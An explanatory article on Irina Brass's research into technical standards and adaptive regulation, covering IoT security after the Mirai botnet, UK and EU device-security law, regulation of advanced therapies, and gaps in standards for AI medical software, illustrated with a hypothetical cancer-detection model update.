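# Irina Brass on technical standards and adaptive regulation for AI and other emerging technologies

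## Who is Irina Brass, and what do technical standards have to do with regulation?

Irina Brass, an associate professor at University College London (UCL), studies how governments regulate technologies that change faster than the law does. Her work often focuses on technical standards, which are documents that set out agreed requirements or guidance for a product, process or service. Standards cover, for example, the pins of a plug and the signals between a phone and a mast. Most are voluntary, but lawmakers, public buyers and large firms rely on them so heavily that a committee of a few dozen experts can end up writing rules that a whole industry follows. Brass has studied this, mostly with co-authors, in connected devices, advanced medicines and medical software. She has also written with Michael Veale on machine learning in public administration.

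### From radio spectrum to connected devices

An undated European University Institute (EUI) profile, *Irina Brass*, lists her as Associate Professor in Regulation, Innovation and Public Policy at UCL's Department of Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy. Her doctorate in Government at the London School of Economics (LSE) was on the role of standards-making organisations in policy for the radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries mobile calls, broadcasts and Wi-Fi.

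Radio spectrum shows why a student of politics would care about technical standards. Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so governments issue licences that formally decide who transmits where. But a licence is little use without equipment that works in the band, and the firms that agree the specifications for that equipment decide much of how people use the band. In *Who runs the radio commons?*, an LSE doctoral thesis, Iordachescu (2015) traced the rules for five frequency bands through four case studies. Iordachescu found that network operators and system developers set the terms of access and use by negotiating over the design of the technology, and that the presence of even an established public authority like the European Commission could not fully explain why the bands differed. LSE's record does not link the thesis to Brass, so the finding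 should not be attributed to her.

Her later work moved to the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning physical objects, from cameras to pacemakers, that sense, send or act on data over a network. Much of this work was part of PETRAS, a British research programme on IoT cybersecurity with funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. She co-led a PETRAS project on standards, regulation and governance for the IoT, then became principal investigator of a project on connected medical devices. *REG MEDTECH* (Brass and Mkwashi, 2022) summarises the medical devices project. She also led work on adaptive regulation for advanced biological therapies in a separate research hub on medicines manufacturing.

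### A researcher inside the system

Brass has also worked in the institutions she writes about. In 2017 the IoT committee of the British Standards Institution (BSI), Britain's national standards body, elected her chair, a post she held until 2021. According to BSI, the committee, called IoT/1, covers the IoT and digital twins (virtual models of physical things) and mirrors a joint committee on the same subjects run by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. A mirror committee develops a national position and presents it to its international counterpart. In addition to this role, IoT/1 oversaw a panel drafting a privacy standard for connected consumer devices, BSI reported.

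BSI (2019) gave her one of that year's three awards for education about standardisation. The award citation mentions her interest in how standards bodies arrive at "consensus knowledge", an agreed expert view on which policy can rest, and her master's courses on how standards, policy and politics relate. From 2020 she sat on BSI's Standards Policy and Strategy Committee. According to BSI's *Learn more about the Standards Policy and Strategy Committee (SPSC) members*, the committee advises the board, sets up technical committees, appoints their chairs and resolves disputes over standards. Her term appears to have ended, since a later BSI page with the same title, which names a chair appointed in September 2025, does not list her.

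So Brass both studies the standards system and takes part in it. This is clearest in a white paper for small firms, Brass, Pothong and Hasham's *Navigating and Informing the IoT Standards Landscape*, which BSI prepared jointly with PETRAS. Its material came largely from a workshop that IoT/1 organised in July 2018, while she was chair, and committee members supplied expert guidance. The paper suggests that standards bodies could lead on building live repositories of IoT vulnerabilities. That would mean more work for bodies like BSI, though this does not make the suggestion wrong. A committee chair also hears things from manufacturers that an outside researcher using a questionnaire probably never would. But work done with BSI is more likely to examine how to improve standards than whether to rely on them.

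Her academic work is less favourable to formal standards bodies. In *Standardising a Moving Target*, Brass, Tanczer, Carr and colleagues (2018) found that de facto standards dominated IoT security. These are specifications that spread through industry use without coming from a formal standards body.

### How experts make a standard

A formal standards body supplies the procedure and the secretariat, but outside experts write the standards. Someone proposes a standard, and if the body accepts the project, a committee drawn from companies, trade associations, consumer groups and public agencies writes a draft. The draft goes out for public comment, and the committee works through the comments and publishes the standard once it reaches consensus. In ISO and IEC usage, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues, and does not require unanimity. Some years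 later the committee reviews the standard and confirms, revises or withdraws it.

The experts volunteer their time, as BSI's *Thanks a million* notes, so taking part is easier for those whose employers pay for the hours. A large manufacturer can afford that more easily than a charity or a start-up.

Britain's wiring rules illustrate this bargaining. The committee behind them has about 60 members, including manufacturers, trade associations, safety organisations and NGOs, who often want different outcomes. When it considered arc fault detection devices, which cut the power when damaged wiring starts to spark, some argued that there was too little evidence that the devices worked. According to BSI, the chair worked with the manufacturers to produce evidence, and the committee eventually agreed to make the devices advisory in certain applications. The compromise is sensible, but the evidence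 came from the companies that sell the devices, which can happen even when everyone acts in good faith.

Standards take years to develop and revise. The 18th edition of the wiring rules came out about ten years after the 17th, with amendments in between. The first international standard on adapting to climate change took from 2015 to 2019. Four years may be tolerable for flood planning, but it is a long time for a product like a smart camera. Four UCL master's students working with BSI concluded that the formal process cannot keep up with disruptive technologies, and explored quicker, "agile" ways to develop standards in response.

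### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard does not become mandatory when BSI or ISO publishes it. The strongest pressure to follow one comes from the law. In the European Union, legislators often write a requirement in general terms (a machine must be safe, for example) and leave the detail to the standards bodies. Once the EU cites the resulting document, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a product that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. A manufacturer may choose another route, but then has to show from scratch that the product complies. Britain's equivalent is the designated standard.

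A public tender can make a standard compulsory for anyone who wants the sale, as when a hospital or council will buy only devices that meet it. With certification, an independent organisation tests the product and lets the maker display a mark, so buyers who have never read the standard can still choose products that meet it. BSI, for example, offers a Kitemark for IoT devices. A contract can also turn a standard into a private obligation between two firms. Brass, Pothong and Hasham reported that small IoT companies had to negotiate device security through contracts with established companies, and suggested that better standards would give the small companies a stronger position in those negotiations and with insurers.

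Evidence on which of these matter most to users is thin. In March 2017, PETRAS, BSI and IoTUK asked organisations why they used IoT cybersecurity standards. Brass and colleagues reported in the 2018 paper that the most common reason was to make products work together, at 22.9%, followed by regulatory compliance at 18.3%, and certification and public tendering at 14.5% each. The results cover only 26 organisations, and each could choose several reasons, so the percentages appear to be shares of all the reasons chosen rather than of respondents. The survey shows that each route operates, but not how much each matters across the economy.

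BSI promotes this flexibility. According to its *Standards Policy & Engagement*, BSI staff explain to government how standards can serve its policy objectives and act as an "alternative to regulation". But a standard can gain nearly the force of law without any legislature having debated its text. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, raise this problem with the European standards now meant to support digital legislation. They accept that the process works well for product compatibility and minimum levels of health and safety, but find serious shortcomings when it is applied to fundamental rights. They want the European Commission to be able to preside over the drafting, as the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports. Their distinction seems right, because almost everyone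 gains when engineers settle the dimensions of a socket among themselves, whereas how much unfairness a system should be allowed to produce is a political question, even when the answer appears in a technical annex.

### Design, performance and target standards

What a standard specifies matters as much as who wrote it. The 2018 paper borrows a distinction from the literature on regulation between design, performance and target standards, which intervene at different points between a cause and a harm. A design standard prescribes the means of prevention, for instance by requiring every petrol car to have a catalytic converter. A performance standard addresses the act that causes the harm, so it would limit what comes out of the exhaust pipe and let the manufacturer decide how to meet that limit. A target standard addresses the harm itself, for instance by limiting how much of a pollutant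 the air in a street may contain.

An inspector can check a design standard at a glance, but it goes out of date as soon as someone invents a better device. A performance standard still applies to the new device, provided there is a reliable test. A target standard comes closest to what people care about, but it's the hardest to enforce against anyone in particular, because no single driver is responsible for the pollution on a street.

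Brass and colleagues give security examples of each type: technical specifications as design standards, risk assessment as a performance standard, and joint responses to incidents by computer emergency teams as a target standard. The examples don't quite match the categories. A risk assessment is a procedure, and a company can carry one out in full and still sell a camera that a stranger can take over. This is a real difficulty for digital products, because a good test of whether a product is secure is much harder to devise than a test of exhaust fumes.

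### Regulation that expects to change

Standards can take years to develop while technology can change in months, so one answer is to write rules with the expectation of changing them. Several overlapping terms describe this approach. Adaptive regulation is designed to be revised as evidence about a technology and its risks comes in. It is called *planned* adaptive regulation when authorities arrange in advance to gather evidence and review the rules. Anticipatory regulation starts earlier, when a technology is too new for much evidence to exist, and relies on scanning for likely problems and consulting widely about what people want from the technology. In experimental regulation, an authority tries out a rule, or an exemption from one, on a small scale or for a limited time to learn from the result. The best-known form is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a firm tests a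 new product under conditions agreed with the regulator.

*A working model for anticipatory regulation*, by the British innovation foundation Nesta, sorts real schemes of this kind into advisory, adaptive and anticipatory modes, according to how much they allow to change. In the advisory mode, the regulator helps a firm fit its product to the existing rules, which change little or not at all. Dubai's financial regulator, for example, created a licence for testing new business models and said it was proposing no new rules. In the adaptive mode, the rules can change too. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority lets firms try products on consumers with safeguards in place, and if a rule turns out to be an unnecessary barrier, the authority can explore changing it after consultation, usually case by case. However, some barriers are set by legislation, which a regulator cannot rewrite.

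In the anticipatory mode, suitable rules may not exist yet. Singapore's Land Transport Authority allowed more flexibility around transport laws so that developers could test driverless cars on public roads, while a committee with public and private members oversaw the work and a research centre tested and improved the technology. Participation also widens in this mode to include cities, civil society and the public. Nesta expects fewer formal regulations at this stage and a larger role for guidelines and self-certified standards, so the documents described above may be used to govern a technology well before any law is passed.

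Nesta uses "anticipatory regulation" for both the whole family of modes and the most forward-looking one. Its adaptive mode is narrower than adaptive regulation in the general sense, because it responds to rules that obstruct promising products. Regulation that responds to evidence of risk has to be able to tighten rules as well as loosen them. Sandboxes are a method rather than a mode, so Nesta places some financial sandboxes under advisory and others under adaptive. Nesta acknowledged that it had found little evidence of any regulator working across all the modes, and that businesses and the public may depend on the stability that flexible rules take away.

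A recent British trial used the experimental method in the field where Brass began. Researchers in a spectrum sandbox built a prototype in which 4G and 5G radios request frequencies from a server and transmit on the ones it assigns (Queen Mary University of London [QMUL], 2025). Assignments took a few seconds, and the system could avoid harmful interference with the national mobile operators. The prototype reached Technology Readiness Level 6, which means it was demonstrated under realistic conditions but was still some way from daily service. The team also worked out how such sharing would operate at every level, from the licensing framework to the technical protocols, and so developed the legal rule and the technical specification together.

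## How can rules for connected devices keep up with new security threats?

In autumn 2016, attackers took control of cameras, video recorders and other connected devices around the world and used them to knock parts of the internet offline. Breaking in took little skill because Mirai, the program behind the attacks, tried a short list of factory-set usernames and passwords on each device, and many owners had never changed them. The attackers then made the devices flood a single target with traffic so that real visitors couldn't get through, a method known as distributed denial of service. Targets included OVH, a French hosting company, and Dyn, whose servers translated web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other. *IoT Needs Regulation to Prevent Botnets* (Walsh, 2016) reported that the attack on Dyn cut people off from Amazon, PayPal and Twitter.

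In *Regulating IoT*, published the following summer, Brass, Tanczer and colleagues described the poor security of such devices as a market failure. They argued that manufacturers had little economic reason to improve it, because security adds to a product's cost and shortens its battery life. The Dyn attack suggests a further reason, which is that buyers won't pay much to prevent harm they don't suffer. The owner of a hijacked camera may have noticed nothing, while the attack harmed Dyn, its customers and the public.

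Honest manufacturers can lose sales. Small firms told Brass, Pothong and Hasham, for their BSI and PETRAS guide, that consumers chose connected products mostly on price. An appliance may last five to ten years, often longer than its maker supplies security updates. If only one company prints the end date for updates on the box, shoppers may prefer a rival that prints nothing. A rule that makes every seller print the date removes that disadvantage.

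### The case against one rule for everything

Brass was wary of uniform rules at first. The research organisation RAND had called for clear, standardised processes for handling personal data across the IoT, and she replied that a one-size-fits-all approach "might be premature at this stage and altogether inappropriate". Her comments appear in *One-size-fits-all approach to internet of things regulation might be inappropriate* (Hill and Davidson, 2016), an article dated 21 October, the day of the Dyn attack. She pointed out that telecoms, competition, data protection and security law already applied to the IoT, as did sector rules like those in healthcare. Extra security could also drain a small sensor's battery or make the sensor unaffordable, but she added that a weakness in one sensor could pass risks on to much larger parts of a system.

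These trade-offs are significant for only some measures. Constant encryption uses power and years of software updates cost money, but giving each camera its own password uses no battery and costs very little. Her warning is therefore a good argument against a long list of universal requirements, but a weak one against a short list.

In the 2017 article, Brass and colleagues noted that the EU and US were promoting "security by design", the principle that manufacturers should build security in from the start, but mostly had not made it binding. They wanted governments to train smaller firms, make it easier for companies and agencies to share information, and reward firms that joined assurance schemes, which would also help insurers price the risk. These measures are sensible, but they mostly rely on goodwill from manufacturers that, according to Brass and colleagues, had little reason to spend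 money on security.

### Too many standards and too little evidence

Governments had plenty of material to choose from if they wanted a short list. For *Standardising a Moving Target*, Brass and colleagues reviewed security guidelines, codes and specifications, mainly from Britain, the EU and the US. They also drew on the March 2017 survey and a workshop, and had begun a series of interviews. The de facto standards that dominated the field came from industry alliances. These standards had some basics in common, but the alliances competed and ran parallel testing and certification schemes.

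Brass, Pothong and Hasham describe a search by BSI for standards relevant to the IoT. The first keyword searches returned more than 400,000 results. Narrowing the search to one sector still left over 50,000, some of them duplicates. Experts had to help refine the keywords to bring the total down to about 400, a process that a start-up with six employees can't carry out.

The survey is much weaker evidence than the document review. Interoperability, the most common reason given for using standards, received 30 ticks although only 26 organisations responded. Organisations ticked the goals supported by the standards they had named, so one that named several standards seems to have been counted several times. Regulatory compliance received 24 ticks, and a couple of organisations with long lists could account for the six-tick difference. The reasons therefore can't be reliably ranked from the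 survey. Nor can it be used to estimate how many firms ignore standards altogether, since those firms were unlikely to answer.

Brass and colleagues identified two larger problems. The first was setting a security baseline for products as different as a toy, a car and a factory sensor. The documents they reviewed didn't even agree on how security related to safety or trustworthiness. The second was that hardly anyone knew which firms had adopted a standard, how well they had implemented it or how often it was reviewed, so nobody could tell whether it worked. The second problem seems worse to methodical regulators, because people can correct a poor baseline only if they can see that it's failing. A later study of IoT security advice, *Systematic Analysis and Comparison* (2022), suggests that the gap persisted. Many organisations had issued guidance, but few researchers had examined it, even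 to check whether manufacturers could understand it.

Firms disagreed about the remedy. Tanczer, Blythe and colleagues, including Brass, reviewed reports from companies and trade associations, including Intel, Microsoft and Ericsson, for the British government in *Summary literature review of industry recommendations and international developments on IoT security*. They found that industry generally favoured self-regulation, whereas independent security researchers like Bruce Schneier often wanted binding rules. But the small firms at the BSI workshop asked for a regulatory framework, with basic provisions for devices that share certain features and further tiers for particular products and uses. That was only one workshop, though it makes sense that small firms would welcome a law that clarified which of 400 documents matter.

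### Planning for the rules to change

A baseline written in 2016 would probably have covered passwords, and attackers would have moved on to other weaknesses. Brass's answer draws on planned adaptive regulation, an idea that predates her work on the IoT. In 2010, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed American environmental, health and safety rules to see how often agencies updated them as knowledge improved. They found only five programmes that tried to do this routinely, including those for air pollution, aircraft safety and medicines.

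Brass's department at UCL co-organised a conference on the subject in January 2016 with the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC). The resulting report, IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), reserves the term for policies that include, from the start, both scheduled reviews and a plan for supplying them with evidence. Without such a plan, officials could reach a review date knowing no more than they did at the start.

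American air quality standards show how this can work. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to revisit its limits for major pollutants periodically. Agency staff review the published research, an independent scientific committee checks their work, and the agency then decides whether to change the limit. IoT regulators have no comparable body of research to wait for. Much of the useful knowledge is held by the people who deal with attacks as they happen.

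Brass and Sowell (2021), in *Adaptive governance for the Internet of Things*, which first appeared online in 2020, built their model around those people. They argued that the new IoT security rules lacked the feedback needed to keep pace with emerging risks. Their model has three parts:

1. A central framework for regulating risk, which can place the same duties on every manufacturer.
2. The expert communities that manage internet security from day to day, and so know which attacks are happening and what stops them.
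3. A knowledge-sharing interface, meaning a planned channel that carries this operational knowledge to the regulator.

The third part, a planned channel between regulators and security experts, is the new one. The two groups have always talked to each other, but often only after a crisis and through personal contacts. Brass and Sowell wanted governments to design the channel along with the regulation, and thought this mattered more than the usual debate about which regulatory instrument to choose.

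Tanczer, Brass and Carr (2018) studied these experts in an earlier article, *CSIRTs and Global Cybersecurity*. They interviewed members of computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), which coordinate the response when an attack hits a network, a company or a country. They concluded that the teams form an "epistemic community", a group of specialists with shared knowledge and norms, and that the teams can sometimes cooperate across borders when diplomats can't. The interviewees may have been generous, since they were describing their own profession. Still, teams in different countries have to work together, because a single attack can involve devices anywhere in the world.

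### One flaw, from detection to a revised rule

Suppose a company sells a home camera that meets every rule in force, including one that requires a different password for each unit. But the feature that lets owners watch from their phones has a flaw that allows a stranger to take over the camera without a password by sending it a certain command.

An internet provider notices first, when thousands of its customers' connections start sending traffic to the same target. It alerts a response team, which finds similar reports from other networks, buys one of the cameras and locates the flaw. The faulty code comes from a supplier that sells it to 11 other brands. Providers can now block some of the traffic and warn customers or cut off their infected devices. But a speaker at a meeting of RIPE, a forum for network operators, pointed out that warnings depend on customers understanding what to do,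 and many have no technical knowledge. At a 2017 workshop, a representative of the response teams' international association said that the teams can mitigate a software flaw but need the vendor to fix it, according to Digital Watch's *International cooperation between CERTS* (2017).

The camera company releases an update within two weeks. Eight of the other brands follow, but three never do. Without an interface, the experts usually move on to the next attack while those three brands stay on sale.

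With one, the team sends the regulator a short record of the flaw, the number of devices affected, the time each brand took to fix it and whether any existing rule would have prevented it. The regulator shouldn't rewrite the law for every bug. But at the next scheduled review it may find 30 similar records, most involving outside suppliers' code and brands that never issued an update. It could then propose that manufacturers keep a list of the software components they buy and supply updates for a minimum period. After consultation, the rule changes, a standards committee works out the technical detail, and the response teams can see over the following years whether such infections become rarer.

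The records would show which devices failed, but the regulator couldn't tell a bad standard from a good one that manufacturers ignored unless someone also recorded which standard each device followed. An interface for incidents therefore also needs compliance data, which the 2018 review found missing.

### Where the model is weakest

The model relies on people whom the regulator doesn't employ. Much of the cooperation between response teams depends on personal trust, and some of it on unpaid time. An expert busy containing an attack won't put a government form first. Public money could pay for the reporting, but official involvement has drawbacks. According to Digital Watch, Tanczer said at the 2017 workshop that states setting up national teams had affected trust networks that took years or decades to build, and Carr warned that working closely with intelligence agencies could make a team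 less effective. Britain's national team sits within the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. This may be the most serious difficulty for Brass and Sowell, since a badly designed interface could damage the relationships that produce the knowledge. It would help if the records sent to the regulator covered flaws and products but didn't name the networks that reported them.

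Industry capture is a risk because many of the best experts work for companies that the rules affect. Antoine (2026), in *Who's behind the wheel?*, notes that firms like Google, Cisco and Microsoft have strong incentives to take part in the bodies that write internet rules, because their products implement those rules and depend on them. In the camera example, a large company that already runs an update service might sincerely recommend a rule that its smaller competitors can't afford. But excluding companies would also exclude much of the expertise. A better safeguard is to have different people supply the evidence, assess it and make the decision, roughly as in American air quality regulation.

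Accountability is a related problem. Moss (2025), in *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy*, observes that unelected regulators tend to base their legitimacy on technical expertise, although their decisions are not purely technical. For instance, a rule on how long manufacturers must support a cheap camera partly determines who should pay. Response teams can report how many old cameras attackers hijack, but a regulator that must give public reasons and answer to Parliament should set the minimum support period.

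Firms may also keep quiet about flaws, because reporting one risks bad publicity, legal claims and perhaps a stricter rule. At the IRGC conference, Oye argued that policies should reward disclosing information about risks and remove the penalties for it. According to IRGC, he also said that firms dislike variable rules and fear that revisions will only tighten them. Brass, Pothong and Hasham partly addressed the disclosure problem by suggesting live repositories of vulnerabilities, which small firms wanted, and a group within BSI's IoT community where members could share vulnerabilities safely. Firms would have more reason to read a repository than to contribute to it, so a legal duty to report serious flaws is probably necessary too.

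The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *The Resilience Approach to Cybersecurity Policy in the Internet of Things Ecosystem* argues that uniform, top-down regulation is likely to fail because the IoT changes constantly, and that policy should protect its ability to adapt. Brass and Sowell agree with much of this diagnosis but would keep central rules, and the 2016 Mirai attacks support their conclusion. Internet companies adapted quickly to the attacks, but that did not stop manufacturers from selling more cameras with the same password.

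### What governments did next

Britain started with a voluntary code of practice for consumer devices in October 2018. The first of its 13 guidelines is "No default passwords", according to DCMS's *Mapping of IoT Security Recommendations, Guidance and Standards* (2018). DCMS, then the government's digital department, had commissioned the review by Tanczer, Brass and colleagues, which includes the same recommendation in its table of good practice. The review was therefore an input to British policy. That doesn't show it led to the guideline, because the table collected advice that at least two earlier reports had already given.

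ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code's main principles into a technical specification in February 2019 and into a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Britain made part of the code law through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, whose security rules took effect on 29 April 2024. Manufacturers of consumer connected products can no longer use universal default passwords. They must also publish a contact for reporting security problems and state how long they will supply security updates. For these duties, Britain chose EN 303 645 from among many standards, and meeting its relevant provisions counts as compliance.

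This is close to the short universal baseline that Brass's early warning left room for, and it deals directly with the weakness that Mirai exploited. It would do less about the hypothetical camera. The manufacturer would have to accept the report of the flaw and honour its published update period, but the law sets no minimum for that period. Companies must tell the authorities when a product breaks the rules, but they have no general duty under this regime to report a new attack on a product that complies. Ministers can adapt the requirements through regulations, without a new Act, but the rules lack the planned flow of evidence.

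The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, goes much further. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, and generally requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years unless the product has a shorter expected life. It also sorts products into tiers. Home security cameras count as "important" products, whose makers can assess their own compliance only if they fully apply harmonised standards or similar approved specifications. Otherwise they need an outside assessor, so they have a strong reason to follow standards that are nominally voluntary.

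When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send a warning within 24 hours to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, with further details within 72 hours. This resembles the knowledge-sharing interface, except that sharing is legally required rather than voluntary. The Act also requires the European Commission to evaluate the law by December 2030 and every four years after that. On paper, these requirements come close to meeting both of IRGC's conditions, but a review every four years is slow for this field, and the reports will help only if they reach the people who revise the rules and standards.

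The Act does not credit Brass and Sowell. A 2016 EU directive had already required operators of essential services to report serious incidents to authorities or response teams, so lawmakers had an obvious model in existing EU law. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the reporting duty applies from 11 September 2026 and most other duties from 11 December 2027. By December 2026 the reporting channel has operated for about three months, which is too short a time to tell whether the reports will change any rule.

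The EU has also used another law, on radio equipment, to impose security requirements on many wireless products since August 2025. The Commission cited the EN 18031 series as supporting standards but restricted their legal effect, so a product that lets its user go without a password is not presumed to comply on that point. Public officials thus refused to accept part of what the experts wrote, which is the kind of check needed to guard against capture of a standards committee.

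Neither the British regime nor the Cyber Resilience Act covers connected medical devices that already fall under medical device law. A security update to one of these devices can also change how a treatment works, so the regulator has to weigh the risk of changing the device against the risk of leaving it as it is.

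## Does adaptive regulation work in medicine, and what do AI medical devices need?

Medicine is a useful test of adaptive regulation because medicines regulators have practised it for longer than regulators of connected cameras. In *Is regulatory innovation fit for purpose?* (2023, first published online in 2022), De Grandis, Brass and Farid examined the EU's rules for advanced therapies, which treat disease with genes, living cells or engineered tissue. They found that the regime has several defining features of adaptive regulation, notably standing procedures for gathering and using new evidence on a product's risks. They also found that people evaluate such regimes inadequately, both against their stated goals and for their value to the public.

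### Approval before the evidence is complete

A company normally tests a medicine in progressively larger trials and applies for approval once it can show that the medicine is safe and effective. This takes years, and for a rare disease there may never be enough patients for a large trial. *Adaptation through Collaboration* lists several faster routes in the EU. With conditional approval, the regulator accepts less complete data for a medicine that meets a serious need, and the company must finish its studies while the medicine is on sale. The approval lasts a year at a time, and each year the regulator decides whether to renew, change or end it. This route has both parts of planned adaptive regulation, a review date and a plan for supplying the evidence. Under another route, a pilot scheme called adaptive pathways, medicines could be approved in stages.

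The first two CAR-T therapies show how much evidence regulators can leave until after approval. In CAR-T, a laboratory modifies a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer, and doctors return them to the patient. Regulators approved each product on the strength of a single phase 2 trial, the middle stage of testing, according to De Grandis, Brass and Petersen's *The promise and perils of biotech in personalized healthcare* (2018). American and European regulators both required risk-management plans and closer monitoring afterwards. A small trial can show that many patients improve, but it's poor at finding rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, a trial of 100 people has about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

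The case for accepting this uncertainty is strong for people with no other treatment. Someone whose leukaemia has resisted every available drug can't wait five years for a larger trial, and safety databases don't record deaths caused by waiting. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* reports that the European Cancer Patient Coalition, which represented over 400 patient groups, backed adaptive pathways as the only potentially life-saving route for people with rare cancers. Payers in several countries opposed the pathways because they expected risk to shift from companies to patients.

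De Grandis, Brass and Petersen accepted that patients with serious unmet needs gain from the faster routes, and asked who might lose. Some trials measure a stand-in for the benefit patients want, such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer survival, and some drugs approved on that basis later proved ineffective. Doctors may also prescribe a drug to people unlike those in the trial. Patients with other illnesses could lose too. The two CAR-T products cost $475,000 and $373,000 per patient in the United States, and a health system that pays such prices may cut cover elsewhere, so other patients could lose effective treatments to fund one whose benefit is uncertain.

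They concluded that the faster routes are justifiable only if regulators can get good evidence after approval and remove products that fail. This condition seems right, but it's hard to meet. Critics told regulators that companies had a poor record of completing post-approval studies, and patients have little reason to join a trial of a drug that their doctor can already prescribe.

Counting approvals won't show whether the regime meets the condition. By the end of 2017, more than 500 clinical trials in Europe had led to nine authorised advanced therapies, four of which had left the market, and the products had reached 111 patients. Gaps between approval and access persist and withdrawals are increasing, according to *Strategic regulatory intelligence for cell and gene therapies* (2026). But a withdrawal may mean that a regulator acted on bad results, as it should, or that a company couldn't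 make money from an effective drug. An evaluation would have to separate these cases. It would also have to measure the demands that adaptive rules place on the staff and resources of hospitals and other organisations, which De Grandis and colleagues found deserve more attention.

Manufacturing adds to those demands because some cell therapies can be stored for only a few hours, so hospital staff may have to finish making them near the bedside. Since July 2025, British rules have allowed this under a licensed control site that supervises every location. A regulator can inspect the control site much as it would a factory, but each hospital still needs people who can make the product correctly.

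### What standards for medical software lacked

A medicine usually stays the same as knowledge about it grows, but software can change. The REG-MEDTECH project studied this problem in connected devices and in software as a medical device, which is software with a medical purpose of its own. Brass led the project from October 2021 to March 2023 in partnership with BSI, with Andrew Mkwashi as her research fellow.

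The researchers reviewed the literature and the relevant standards, including those still in development, and interviewed 14 people. In April 2022 they held a roundtable of about 45 people with BSI and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in Britain. Brass and Mkwashi list 12 participants from health facilities but only three from device manufacturers, so the roundtable was better suited to finding problems with using devices than with building them. The project also produced a free tool that maps existing and planned standards, which should help firms find the ones they need, a difficulty that small IoT companies faced.

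Mkwashi and Brass's white paper followed in August 2022, with recommendations for standards bodies, regulators and international organisations. They wanted accountable management of data throughout a device's life, from input and storage to analysis, including controls on data quality and integrity. According to UCL (2022), these controls were largely missing from standards and regulatory guidance. Quality means roughly that the data are accurate, complete and representative of the patients, and integrity means that they stay intact and attached to the right person. One manufacturer at the roundtable said that standards didn't capture the need for diverse clinical data. A model trained without such data can learn the quirks of one hospital's records and then fail at another.

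The white paper identified several other gaps. It was unclear who was liable when a developer, a manufacturer and a hospital all contributed to a failure, or how to assign a risk class to a product whose behaviour changes. Some connected devices had no clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities and supplying updates. New devices had to work with old hospital equipment, which could expose them to attack. Manufacturers lacked practical ways to show that a complex model was explainable or free of serious bias.

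Working with BSI may have influenced the project's choice of standards as the remedy. But the finding on data has held up well, because MHRA later found much the same problem in trials with real products.

### What clinicians do when a device fails

Brass's team then asked what happens in a hospital when the technology goes wrong. In February 2023 they held a one-day workshop in London with 52 people, including 20 clinicians, 14 academics, six manufacturers and four people from standards bodies. The team described the workshop in a 2023 report and analysed the notes in a journal article, *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* (Straw, Brass and colleagues, 2024).

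After talks and a general discussion, groups worked through six fictional scenarios based on published cases. In one, a cyberattack disabled laboratory equipment and drug pumps on a ward. In another, ventilators that adjusted their own settings malfunctioned in intensive care. Five people took notes, and four researchers then sorted the material into themes.

The clinicians rarely suspected a device unless someone gave them a reason to, and one said that "99.9% of clinicians wouldn't expect a device to fail". Once they suspected one, most groups wanted to switch it off, even though they recognised that this could cause delays and more harm. Neither reaction is safe for a patient who depends on a ventilator. The groups facing hospital cyberattacks agreed that hospitals should treat such attacks as major incidents, like a terrorist attack, with extra staff and a plan for which patients to treat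 first. They gave priority to patients whose treatment depended most on the compromised equipment.

Participants also described a real case in which signals from two fetal monitors overlapped and one baby's readings went to the wrong mother, so a woman had an emergency caesarean meant for someone else. The white paper was concerned with this kind of data integrity failure. In another case, a 35-year-old woman with diabetes died unexpectedly while using an insulin pump. Her husband threw the pump away before anyone examined it, so nobody could establish whether it had contributed to her death.

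Clinicians said they had no time to report faults and that manufacturers should monitor their own devices. Manufacturers held clinicians responsible for patients with implanted devices, and said commercial confidentiality limited what they could disclose. Participants also disagreed on whether reporting was compulsory. These disagreements would make the knowledge-sharing interface that Brass and Sowell proposed for connected devices harder to build in medicine. Doctors may also see a patient getting worse without realising that a device is the cause, whereas a security response team usually knows it's dealing with an attack.

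Straw and colleagues recommended training, incident plans and short guides from manufacturers for clinical staff. They acknowledged that their sample was small and didn't cover specialties such as radiology and oncology. They also recruited through their own networks, which probably attracted people unusually interested in digital failures. The cases are anecdotes that nobody checked against records, and a tabletop exercise shows only what people think they would do. The workshop is good evidence that these problems exist, but it can't show how common they are.

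### One software update and three checks

Suppose a company sells software that looks for cancer in digital images of tissue. An outside assessor approved version 1, which found 90% of the cancers in a test set of 1,000 cancerous slides. A year later, the company retrains the model on more images. Version 1.1 finds 93%, and the company wants to send it to every hospital.

The model is better on average but worse on slides from an older type of scanner, which the new training images barely included. On the 100 slides from older scanners, it now misses 25 cancers instead of 10. On the other 900, it misses 45 instead of 90.

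The pre-market check covered version 1 and the company's claims about it, because version 1.1 didn't exist yet. The assessor will see version 1.1 only if the company treats the update as a significant change. The company might reasonably decide that it isn't one, since the results are better and the purpose is the same. Even a second assessment would miss the problem if the assessor looked only at the average result.

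A data quality standard could reveal the problem before release by requiring separate results for each type of scanner. However, the committee has to know that scanners matter, and it can't list every source of variation in advance. It also shouldn't decide whether finding 45 more cancers in one group justifies missing 15 more in another. In this case, the company could avoid that choice by leaving version 1 in hospitals with older scanners, but only if it knows about the difference.

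Post-market monitoring can catch causes that nobody predicted, because it follows actual patients. But it's slow, since a missed cancer may come to light only when the patient returns months later. A hospital with an older scanner and 40 of these cancers a year would expect one miss per quarter from version 1 and two or three from version 1.1, an increase that is hard to distinguish from bad luck. If 20 such hospitals pooled their results, they would see misses rise from about 20 a quarter to 50. But their records would have to include the scanner type and software version, and someone would have to be responsible for checking them.

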